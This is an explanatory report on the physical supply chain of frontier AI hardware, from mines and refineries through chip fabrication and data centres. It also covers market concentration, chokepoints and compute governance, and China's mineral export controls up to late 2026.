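# The material supply chain of frontier AI and its use in governance

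## The hardware behind frontier AI, from ore to data centre

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time, runs on physical machines. Its supply chain consists of the mines, refineries, chip factories, assembly plants and data centres that make those machines and keep them running. In the field, "compute" refers to both the machines and the computing capacity they supply. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the chain as a stack in which models depend on compute, compute on chips, and chips on electricity and refined minerals. A firm is upstream of the firms it supplies, so a copper mine is far upstream and a company that trains chatbots is near the downstream end.

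The most important chip in frontier AI hardware is the AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the world's accelerators and sells them as graphics processing units (GPUs), a name left over from their first use in video games. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators work inside servers, computers that do jobs for other computers over a network. A data centre is a building that supplies many servers with power, cooling and network connections.

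This section follows one server, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA began to ship in volume in the second half of 2026. It fills a cabinet, called a rack, and connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) so that they act as one very large GPU. According to NVIDIA, it has 1.3 million components and weighs about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms). NVIDIA (2026) counts hundreds of supply-chain partners for the Vera Rubin family, 150 of them in Taiwan, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, presumably not including mines.

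### Ore, metal and chemicals

The chips themselves are made of silicon, which comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Smelters heat the quartz with carbon to get silicon metal, and chemical plants purify the metal until it is almost entirely silicon. Wafer makers then melt it, draw it into a single large crystal, saw it into thin discs and polish them into wafers. The largest wafer makers are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese. The standard wafer for advanced chips is 12 inches across.

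Gallium has no deposits of its own, so refiners, nearly all in China, recover traces of it from aluminium ore. Manufacturers use it mostly in the chips around the accelerator, such as those that convert electrical power or send signals as light.

Most of the other metals go from mine to smelter to refinery, often across several borders. The Democratic Republic of Congo is a leading source of tantalum, which comes from an ore called coltan. The Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung supply much of the world's tin. Ore from a working mine can become refined metal within weeks or months, but opening a new mine often takes more than a decade.

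It is hard to say how much of each metal an AI server contains, because manufacturers do not disclose their designs. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) instead gives estimates for an ordinary server, which weighs 15.8 kilograms, including 12.27 kilograms of iron and its alloys. The table shows the other metals for which the paper lists a use.

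| Material | Grams in an ordinary server | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 1,420 | Chassis, heat sinks |
| Copper | 1,000 | Wiring, circuit boards, heat sinks |
| Tin | 60 | Solder |
| Tungsten | 10 | Connections inside chips |
| Rare earths | 0.7 to 5 | Magnets in hard disks |
| Gold | 1.2 | Connectors, circuit boards |
| Tantalum | 0.3 | Capacitors, which store and smooth electric charge |

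The Vera Rubin rack weighs about as much as 115 of these servers. Multiplying the table by 115 would give only a rough estimate of the rack's contents, because AI servers carry larger currents through thicker copper and shed heat through liquid-cooled copper or aluminium plates.

### From wafer to accelerator

NVIDIA owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. In a fabrication plant, or fab, machines deposit a thin film on a blank wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, etch away the areas the pattern leaves exposed, rinse off the residue, and repeat the process for the next layer. Projecting the pattern is called lithography. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that can print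 with it.

Besides silicon, the fab uses tungsten and copper for the connections, fluorinated gases for etching, ultra-pure water for rinsing and large amounts of electricity. Schön and colleagues cite a count of about 300 chemicals, more than 50 types of equipment and over 1,000 steps for this stage alone. A wafer usually takes three months or more to complete these steps.

The finished wafer is a disc covered in identical rectangles of circuitry, called dies. Engineers call chips that calculate "logic", to distinguish them from memory chips, which store data. Leading-edge logic is made with the newest manufacturing processes, which have names such as "3 nanometre". *Methodology*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it estimates the supply of chip components, puts the price of a finished 3-nanometre wafer at around $20,000 and its yield at dozens of usable accelerator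 dies. A Rubin GPU has two dies with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At dozens of dies per wafer, all 144 GPU dies in the rack would fit on a handful of wafers.

The memory comes from other factories. An accelerator can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the logic. HBM is a stack of memory chips connected by copper-filled holes through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes, so the rack holds more than 20 terabytes.

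Packaging joins logic and memory in one unit. Testing the logic wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. TSMC then sets the good dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections for a modern AI chip. TSMC calls its process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The substrate is a small layered board underneath, which spreads the interposer's tiny contacts far enough apart for soldering.

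Kinsus in Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea supply NVIDIA with substrates, and Amkor and SPIL provide it with additional packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. Adding production capacity takes far longer. Kinsus agreed in November 2026 to expand its substrate capacity for NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's target date for the extra capacity is the third quarter of 2028.

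### From circuit board to data centre

Assemblers solder the packaged accelerator onto a printed circuit board with capacitors, power converters and connectors. Each main board in the Vera Rubin rack holds two GPUs, one CPU and about 17,000 components in all. Each main tray holds two of these boards, and the rack has 18 main trays plus nine trays of switches that pass data among the GPUs. About 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack link everything. The main trays have no loose cables, hoses or fans inside. NVIDIA says this cuts the time to assemble a tray from nearly two hours to five minutes, and in a later post the company gives the time as one minute.

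Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron of Taiwan build these systems, as do Dell, HPE and Supermicro of the United States and Lenovo of China. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes server assembly as much harder to trace than chip manufacturing, because so many cheaper parts go into a rack. Assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. The stages from blank wafer to finished server add up to roughly half a year, not counting time spent in queues.

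The buyers are mostly cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, and AI developers with their own data centres. By late July 2026, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Google Cloud were running Vera Rubin racks, and a third, Nebius, had received its first in Finland.

A data centre holds processors, memory, networking equipment, cooling systems and backup power (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Its materials are mostly different from those in the chips. The shell is steel and concrete, transformers and power cables contain a great deal of copper, and many pumps and fans have motors with rare-earth magnets. Batteries and diesel generators supply electricity during power cuts.

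Data centres also depend on the electricity grid, which requires more copper and steel, and on power stations that run on gas, coal or uranium. Renewable power needs minerals too, but in a different mix. Akimitsu points to the refined silicon in solar cells, the rare-earth magnets and copper in wind turbines, and the graphite and lithium in grid batteries.

Frontier AI hardware has two sets of inputs, those for the accelerator and those for the data centre around it. A shortage in one has different effects from a shortage in the other. The cost estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* cover the first set (logic, memory, packaging, substrate, board and final assembly) and exclude the second (networking, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land).

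Chip factories use silicon, gallium, tungsten, tantalum and process chemicals in small amounts, often at extreme purity, and cannot easily replace one with another. The building and the grid need bulk goods such as copper (which chips also use), steel, magnets, batteries and fuel, for which data centres compete with housebuilders, carmakers and other buyers. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the number of accelerators that can be made, while a shortage of transformers can leave finished accelerators without a place to run.

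A data centre usually takes a year or more to build, and connecting it to the grid may take longer. Marciniak observes that developers can sometimes plan or contract for a large power plant faster than for a high-voltage line, which needs permits, land and lengthy construction.

### Resale or scrap

A data centre building outlasts the accelerators inside it. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) assumes that a GPU lasts four years. Schön and colleagues cite a study of Google's TPUs that uses six years, and they put the life of a data centre building at about 20 years. On those figures, one building would house three to five generations of accelerators. The four- and six-year figures are assumptions used to spread environmental impact over time, so they are weak evidence of when the hardware breaks.

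Owners often have reason to replace an accelerator while it still works, because a newer one does more computation with the same electricity. The old accelerator may be given less demanding work or sold to another user. Otherwise it goes to a recycler, who can remove the boards and sell them to a smelter for their copper and gold.

### Compute governance

Compute governance means steering the development of AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute. Its advocates focus on hardware because few factories can make AI accelerators, whereas anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and send it around the world at almost no cost. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose that governments track chips along their supply chain, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.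 According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), present-day AI chips are also fairly easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

If hardware offers a way to steer AI, it matters who can use control of the supply chain, and for what. A government may have a refinery or foundry on its territory, and a company may be the only maker of some machine, but these facts alone don't determine how much either can get others to do. It matters just as much who loses money, health, land or water because of the chain. These people may include miners, factory workers, those who live beside the plants and data centres, and households that share a grid with them.

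## Measuring concentration and when it gives power

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny ones scores close to zero. Squaring the shares makes large suppliers count disproportionately. A firm with 60 per cent of sales adds 3,600 points, while six firms with 10 per cent each add 600 in total.

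The economist Albert Hirschman introduced a version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 1945, in a book about how large states turn other countries' dependence on their trade into political power. Today the index is used mainly by competition authorities. American agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes a good worked example, because it has only three makers. Akimitsu reports an HHI of 4,174 for it but states only the largest of the three shares, about 57 per cent. The other two are in the quarterly figures of the market-research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57 per cent of the market, Samsung 22 and Micron 21:

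57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Here that number is about 2.4 rather than three because SK Hynix is much bigger than the others.

The shares are correct, but they cover a single quarter, and shares in this market change quickly. Two quarters earlier they were 64, 15 and 21 percent, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,762. By the second quarter of 2026 they were 50, 33 and 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding), which gives 3,913. Throughout this period, an accelerator company could buy from the same three firms.

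### Concentration along the chain

Akimitsu scores stages from AI models to mines on this scale and concludes that concentration is modest downstream and rises steeply towards the raw materials. But the index counts firms for models, cloud computing and chips, and countries for minerals. A country with twenty competing refineries counts as one supplier, so switching from firms to countries can raise the score even if the market hasn't changed.

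The table shows scores by firm and by country where the data allow. The firm scores and all the mineral scores are Akimitsu's. The country scores in the first five rows come from adding up the shares of firms from the same country, and some are minimums because the smaller suppliers' shares are missing.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | about 5,450 |
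| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | at least 3,969 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 6,682 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | no figure | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | no figure | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | no figure | 8,100 |
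| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | no figure | 6,241 |
| Copper refining | 48% (China) | no figure | 2,584 |
| Copper mining | 23% (Chile) | no figure | 1,206 |

Concentration by country does not rise steadily along the chain. Copper mining, at the upstream end, has the lowest country score, and a machine in the middle of the chain has the highest. Cloud computing scores 1,410 by company but almost 4,000 by country, because the three biggest providers are all American.

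Akimitsu acknowledges that the model layer looks very different when measured by country, and gives it a score of 5,539 for 2026. That score is based on the number of frontier models released by each country's developers, and covers only 23 models from part of the year. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, for a score of about 4,040. The table's figure of 5,450 is instead based on traffic on OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. In July 2026, about 66 per cent of that traffic went to Chinese models and 33 per cent to American ones. Both measures are uncertain, partly because OpenRouter is a single platform with its own kind of customer, but both give scores far above the 1,800 mark.

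Part of the claim holds. Among firms, the markets for models and cloud computing are much less concentrated than those for HBM, packaging and lithography. Among minerals, refining is more concentrated than mining in all four cases where Akimitsu has figures for both, and mining is more concentrated than reserves. Graphite's concentration index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China has 32 per cent of the reserves and does 93 per cent of the processing. This matters for policy because a government whose country lacks deposits can still pay for a refinery.

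The sample of minerals is small, however, and probably not typical. Akimitsu scores seven, most of which already worry governments, and leaves out iron, aluminium, tin and tantalum, which are all used in servers. For AI accelerators and leading-edge logic, the paper gives no full index, only the leading share: 86 per cent for one firm and 92 per cent for Taiwan. Squaring those shares gives a minimum index of 7,396 by firm and 8,464 by country. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to who owns AI compute.

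Even perfectly measured market shares would not show who depends on whom, because a buyer can rely entirely on a supplier with 10 per cent of the market. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) extracts relationships between organisations, such as supply deals and investments, from more than 13,000 public documents, and builds a network of about 9,700 of them. The network covers deals among AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers better than it covers refineries, because the searches started from 36 model providers. It also leaves out private contracts.

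### Higher prices and lost supply

A dominant supplier can hurt its customers by charging more or by refusing to sell. For many of the materials in a chip, charging more would hurt customers very little.

Suppose a product costs C to make and contains x units of some input at price p. The input's share of the cost, usually written θ, is px/C. If the price rises by a small amount dp, the cost of the product rises by x times dp. As a fraction of the original cost, that is:

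dC/C = x·dp/C = (px/C) × (dp/p) = θ × (dp/p)

So the percentage rise in the product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by θ. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages an elasticity, and here it equals the input's share of cost. For a small price change, this holds even if the manufacturer responds by using less of the input, because a manufacturer that was already using the cheapest mix saves almost nothing by adjusting it slightly.

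Large price rises need a separate calculation. Take an input that makes up 0.05 per cent of the cost of a $10,000 chip, or $5. If its price goes up tenfold and the manufacturer uses as much as before, the input costs $50 and the chip $10,045, an increase of 0.45 per cent. If the manufacturer can economise on the input, the increase is smaller. (The 0.05 per cent is only an illustration. Akimitsu describes gallium's share of a chip's cost as negligible and doesn't put a number on it.)

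Chipmakers in this position could outbid most other users for whatever was on the market. They are in trouble only when too little is for sale at any price, because they can't make the chip without the $5 ingredient. Akimitsu therefore concludes that the threat from these materials is lost supply. This fits evidence Akimitsu cites from other industries. The economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat found that natural disasters that hit suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the input was specialised and hard to replace.

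The argument doesn't extend to expensive inputs. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. A 10 per cent rise in server prices would add about 6 per cent to that total, so a company that dominates accelerators can do damage just by raising prices.

### From concentration to leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what others do by granting, withholding or attaching conditions to an input. A supplier gets the most leverage from a chokepoint, a stage controlled by so few firms or states, and so hard to replace, that losing it stops production downstream. A high HHI shows only that few firms or states control a stage, not that the stage is hard to replace.

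Japan, for example, has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which are used in making wafers. That share alone gives an HHI of at least 7,744 by country, above the score for cobalt refining. But Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, points out that the technology is relatively simple and that the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make wafer handlers too. If Japan stopped exporting them, these countries could probably make more. Nobody could replace ASML's EUV machines in this way. American firms have 96 per cent of the market for chip-design software, but Lin argues that design may be harder to control in the long run because software is easier to transfer than machinery. The market shares date from about 2021, but the difference between simple and complex equipment should change more slowly.

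Buyers may also manage without the input. Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt, and their share of the electric-car battery market grew from about 10 per cent in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. China still refines most of the world's cobalt, but a growing part of the battery industry no longer needs it. Rare-earth magnets are much harder to replace, since the usual alternative, ferrite, has about a tenth of the magnetic strength. Akimitsu adds that manufacturers mostly respond to high prices by using less of a material and seldom switch to another, so a substitute that exists in theory may help little in the first year of a shortage.

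How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast somebody can build new capacity. A new refinery takes time to build and can also be hard to finance. An established producer can sell below cost until a newcomer gives up, and investors who expect this won't fund the newcomer. A guaranteed buyer or a minimum price can protect the newcomer, but someone has to pay for that protection.

Stockpiles fill the gap until the new capacity is ready. A factory with six months of gallium in store and a new supplier four months away can keep running through an embargo, but one with a month's stock and a five-year wait will have to stop. When an input is a tiny share of a product's cost, price rises do no real harm and stockpiling is cheap. If the share is 0.05 per cent, a year's supply costs 0.05 per cent of a year's production costs, plus storage. Chipmakers that run out of such a material have usually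 either chosen not to stockpile it or found that it degrades in storage.

An embargo on machines such as EUV scanners works slowly because it mainly limits future capacity. A fab that already has its scanners can keep printing wafers after ASML stops selling to it, as long as it can get parts and maintenance. An embargo on a gas or metal that the fab uses every day takes effect as soon as the stock runs out.

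### Headquarters, territory and legal authority

All this concerns how badly the buyer needs the supplier. A government that wants to use the supplier's position must also be able to give the supplier orders, which depends partly on where the supplier has its headquarters and does its work.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, among them helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. A country has a "position" in an element if a supplier has its headquarters there or if the activity takes place on its territory, and the report records the two separately. Switzerland has nine positions through Swiss companies but only one through production and operations on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory,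 including the assembly and testing of chips for other companies.

The two positions give governments different powers. A government can often forbid a domestic company from selling to a particular customer, even from a factory abroad. A government that hosts a foreign-owned factory can close it or stop its goods at the border, but it can't make the parent company keep sending designs, parts and engineers. Liu and Turobov caution that neither position by itself establishes government control.

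The number of positions a country holds does not measure its power either. *AI sovereignty is an illusion* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), an article based on the same research, ranks Japan second, behind the United States and ahead of China. But a position counts as one whether the country has a monopoly or a single minor producer. The count is more useful for finding what governments overlook. For example, Japan has strengths in 69 elements, and its policy documents mention three of them.

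EUV lithography shows how complicated legal authority can be. ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands, but Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the optics, and Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, provides parts of the light source. Liu and Turobov conclude that three countries hold this chokepoint jointly and that none of them can exploit it alone. This is right if exploiting it means choosing which customers can buy, because the finished machines ship from the Netherlands and need Dutch permission. Any of the three could probably halt production by withholding its part, but its own allies would go without machines too. An HHI of 10,000 for ASML therefore doesn't mean that one government has all the power.

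### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of how states use such positions is "weaponized interdependence", from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global networks often develop hubs through which much of the money, information or goods must pass. A state with legal authority over a hub can put pressure on everyone who needs it, provided its own laws and agencies allow this. Farrell and Newman were responding to earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had argued that global networks make countries depend on each other, which discourages coercion, and that lopsided dependence would tend to even out over time.

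"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can use its authority over a network's hub. With the "chokepoint effect", the state cuts an opponent off from the network. With the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which a guard can watch every cell, it collects information from what passes through the hub. Compute governance could use both. A government with authority over a foundry could block deliveries, or use the order books to find out who was acquiring large amounts of compute.

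Farrell and Newman's evidence comes from two cases. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers with each other, the United States and its allies can both collect information and cut others off, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to make companies cut whole countries off. Its army and market are the same in both cases, so the difference in its powers supports the emphasis on law and institutions. Neither case involves physical goods, and a factory can stockpile metal in a way that a bank can't stockpile access to a messaging system. For supply chains, Farrell and Newman offer only anecdotal evidence.

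*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using one's place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". That limit matters for hardware because the advantage shrinks once buyers can get the input from outside the system, and a threat to withhold it gives them a reason to look for other sources.

The buyer may also have something to withhold. ASML is again the example in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026). It can't sell EUV machines to China because of American pressure on Europe. If Washington also stops the sale of older machines, China might hold back rare earths. A state considering such a step has to weigh the harm it can do against the harm it would suffer in return, and its allies may bear part of the harm. The Netherlands would lose ASML's sales, and European manufacturers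 could lose their rare earths, because of an American policy.

Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan argue that governments are so preoccupied with collecting chokepoints that they neglect what happens when everyone does it. Each country's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to the others, which respond in kind, and all of them end up less secure. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. Akimitsu notes that since China began to restrict gallium exports in 2023, companies have announced projects to recover the metal in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States, and that none of these projects needs a new mine.

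## Minerals, refining and export bans

AI accelerators are mostly copper, unlike ordinary servers, which are mostly steel. One such accelerator is the NVIDIA A100, which AI companies bought in large numbers after its release in 2020. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) gives measurements of the A100 from an earlier study, *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025). For that study, researchers took an A100 apart, ground up the pieces, burned off the plastic and dissolved the residue in acid. They heated the solution in a plasma, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths.

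| Element | Grams in one A100 | Where most of it is |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 | Heat sink |
| Iron | 45.5 | Circuit board |
| Tin | 20.3 | Heat sink and circuit board |
| Silicon | 13.4 | Circuit board |
| Nickel | 11.1 | Heat sink |
| Chromium | 5.7 | Processor and memory package |
| Silver | 0.55 | Heat sink |
| Antimony | 0.085 | Heat sink |
| Gold | 0.043 | Heat sink |

One A100 contains more copper than an ordinary server, and about 95 per cent of that copper is in the heat sink. The package that holds the processor and memory contains less than 4 grams of silicon. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) likewise attributes nearly all the metal depletion caused by making a graphics card to parts other than the processor and memory.

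The researchers found 32 elements, but no gallium, germanium, tungsten, tantalum or rare earths, even though one of the acid treatments was meant to pick up gallium and tantalum. Some tungsten is almost certainly present, because foundries use it for connections inside chips. The method probably missed it because there was too little to detect or because the acids failed to dissolve it. Several of the materials that governments fight over are present only in very small amounts by weight.

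### How much metal a model uses

Falk and colleagues assign metal to a model according to how much of the chips' working lives its training uses up:

metal = m × C / (F × L × u)

Here m is the mass of the metal in one chip, C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, F is the chip's peak number of operations per second, L is its working life in seconds, and u is the share of peak speed it reaches in practice. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, or 9.8 × 10²¹ in a year. Reported values of u range from about 20 to 60 per cent. For most language models, C is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on).

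In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to their own small Portuguese-language models. Their ten training runs took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. An A100 that works for three years at 60 per cent of its peak delivers 1.8 × 10²² operations. The runs therefore used a little over 22 per cent of one A100's life, which corresponds to 0.307 kilograms of copper.

Other ways of counting give much bigger answers. Three of the four base models started from Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba had already trained, and including that training adds 105.63 kilograms of copper. But many other developers build on Qwen3, and if each of them counted that training in full, they would count the same copper many times. The 0.307 kilograms also leaves out the chips used to generate synthetic training text, a job that took 69 per cent of the project's measured electricity. If chip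 use was proportional to electricity use, the project's own share of copper was closer to 1.7 kilograms.

Training a frontier model with 10²⁷ operations, nearly 60 times what Falk and colleagues estimate for GPT-4, would use up the lifetimes of about 85,000 A100s if each chip lasts three years and runs at 40 per cent of peak. Those chips would contain 116 tonnes of copper and 7 kilograms of antimony. The world's mines produce more than 20 million tonnes of copper a year.

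Nobody would train such a model on A100s now. A chip ten times as fast with the same metal content would cut the copper to about 12 tonnes. Counting the rest of the rack raises the total again. The Vera Rubin rack weighs 25 kilograms per GPU, so 8,500 chips in such racks would amount to more than 200 tonnes of equipment.

The assumed GPU lifetime matters as much as the chip's speed, because doubling it halves the result. Falk and colleagues assume one to three years, partly because GPUs in one supercomputer study failed after 2.8 years on average. Other researchers assume four or six years. The formula otherwise works fairly well. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which equals around 3,250 two-year GPU lifetimes, and the formula gives 2,515.

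Falk and colleagues also estimate that training GPT-4 required 7 tonnes of toxic material. All but about 90 kilograms of this is copper, which they count as toxic because its dust and vapours are dangerous during mining and processing. The estimates leave out waste rock, losses in refining and any use of the chips after training.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Mines have to be where the ore is, but refineries can be built wherever power is cheap, skilled workers are available and the authorities tolerate the waste. Large refineries also have lower costs per tonne, so refining tends to be concentrated in a few places. Akimitsu concludes that this concentration is man-made rather than geological.

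Pollution is part of the explanation. Schön and colleagues report that alumina refineries leave about 1.35 tonnes of caustic "red mud" for every tonne of alumina, the aluminium oxide that smelters turn into aluminium. They also cite a study that found raised levels of rare earths in the air downwind of waste ponds at Baotou, China's largest rare-earth centre. Countries that closed or refused to allow such plants got cleaner air and water but came to depend on China.

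Gallium can be recovered from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains roughly 50 grams of it per tonne. An alumina refinery dissolves the bauxite in hot caustic soda, crystallises the alumina out and reuses the liquid. Gallium also dissolves, and it builds up in the liquid with each cycle. A refinery can recover the gallium by passing the liquid through a resin that captures it, washing it off the resin and separating the metal with an electric current. Specialist firms then purify it for use in chips.

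The world mines more than 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing an estimated 20,000 tonnes of gallium. Refiners recover less than 1,000 tonnes. Most refiners don't extract it because the whole gallium market was worth less than 1 per cent of the alumina market before China's export controls. Chinese refineries added recovery equipment on a large scale in the early 2010s, and the price fell. Producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany then stopped production. The United States had already ended primary production in 1987.

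China's 99 per cent share covers only primary gallium, which comes from ore. Firms in Japan, North America and Europe also recycle gallium from the scrap that wafer makers produce, so the figure somewhat overstates China's share of total supply.

Rare earths are harder to replace. They are chemically so alike that separating them can take hundreds of rounds of mixing with solvents, and much of the expertise is in China. China also mines about two-thirds of the world's supply, and the heavier rare earths come mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. China mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten, so a refinery elsewhere would still need a source of ore or scrap.

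### Helium and high-purity quartz

Helium, a material outside China's control, often appears on lists of chokepoints. Fabs use it to cool wafers and flush out equipment. Producers separate it from natural gas, and the United States and Qatar supply most of the world's helium. Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply at its liquefied-gas plants and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, so a war in the Gulf can cut off that entire share at once. Liquid helium slowly boils away, which limits stockpiling to weeks or a few months.

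Losing Qatar's helium supply is a short-term danger to fabs that rely on it, especially in South Korea. But fabs can recycle helium and outbid most other buyers for it, so no single state can cut off the whole industry.

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of the natural quartz that is pure enough comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where two companies mine it. Hurricane Helene halted both companies' operations in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, and buyers used their stocks in the meantime. Spruce Pine would be a chokepoint if it closed for a year or more, which has never happened. Synthetic quartz exists but costs more.

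### China's export controls

China announced its first controls on chip metals in July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced limits on exports of chipmaking machines. From 1 August 2023, exporters of gallium and germanium needed a licence and had to name the final user. China added graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024.

The ban on exports to the United States followed on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Guangxi News's *Commerce Ministry Partly Suspends Export Controls on the US* (2026) reprints the text of the ban. The first clause bans exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users. Under the second, China will "in principle" not license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (such as industrial diamond) to the United States, and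 will check graphite exports more strictly. Anyone in any country who passes the Chinese goods on to American buyers is liable under Chinese law.

In February 2025 China began to require export licences for tungsten and four other metals, and on 4 April it did the same for seven medium and heavy rare earths. Asiatopro's *Which Chinese Rare-Earth Controls Are in Force Now* (2026) explains that samarium, dysprosium and terbium, three of the seven, go into permanent magnets. Japan's trade agency considered these the most disruptive controls of 2025, based on enquiries from companies.

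The rules of 9 October 2025 were much broader. They added five more rare earths, the equipment for refining them, and battery materials. They also covered products made outside China that contained more than a small share of Chinese rare earths or depended on Chinese processing technology. Officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

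President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in response. He and President Xi agreed a one-year truce in South Korea at the end of October. According to SunMedia's *US-China Rare-Earth Truce Extended by Only Two Months* (2026), China paused the October rules and promised to buy American farm goods, and the United States cut one of its tariffs by 10 percentage points. The United States also paused a new rule extending its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 November 2025, China's commerce ministry (2025) suspended the second clause of the December 2024 ban until 27 November 2026.

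Both pauses have since been renewed, but only for about two months. The October rules are on hold until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The other pause runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to the commerce ministry's notice of 23 November 2026, published by Xinhuanet. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives this end date but also describes the pause as running "through 2027", which is incorrect.

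| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US (December 2024) | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for tungsten and four other metals (February 2025) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
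| Wider rare-earth, equipment and battery rules (October 2025) | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

### Effects on prices and supply

China exported no gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month of export licensing, and shipments have only partly recovered since. The European price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, and the price of gallium more than doubled over roughly the same period. No accelerator production is known to have stopped for lack of either metal, as one would expect while some metal is still for sale and makes up a tiny part of a chip's cost.

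Traders also got around the ban on sales to the United States. Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban, and much of the antimony was probably Chinese. China's threat to prosecute foreign middlemen didn't stop this trade, though it may have made it more expensive.

The rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 did more damage. By May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets were down by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week. Manufacturers could not complete their products without the magnets, and carmakers held small stocks.

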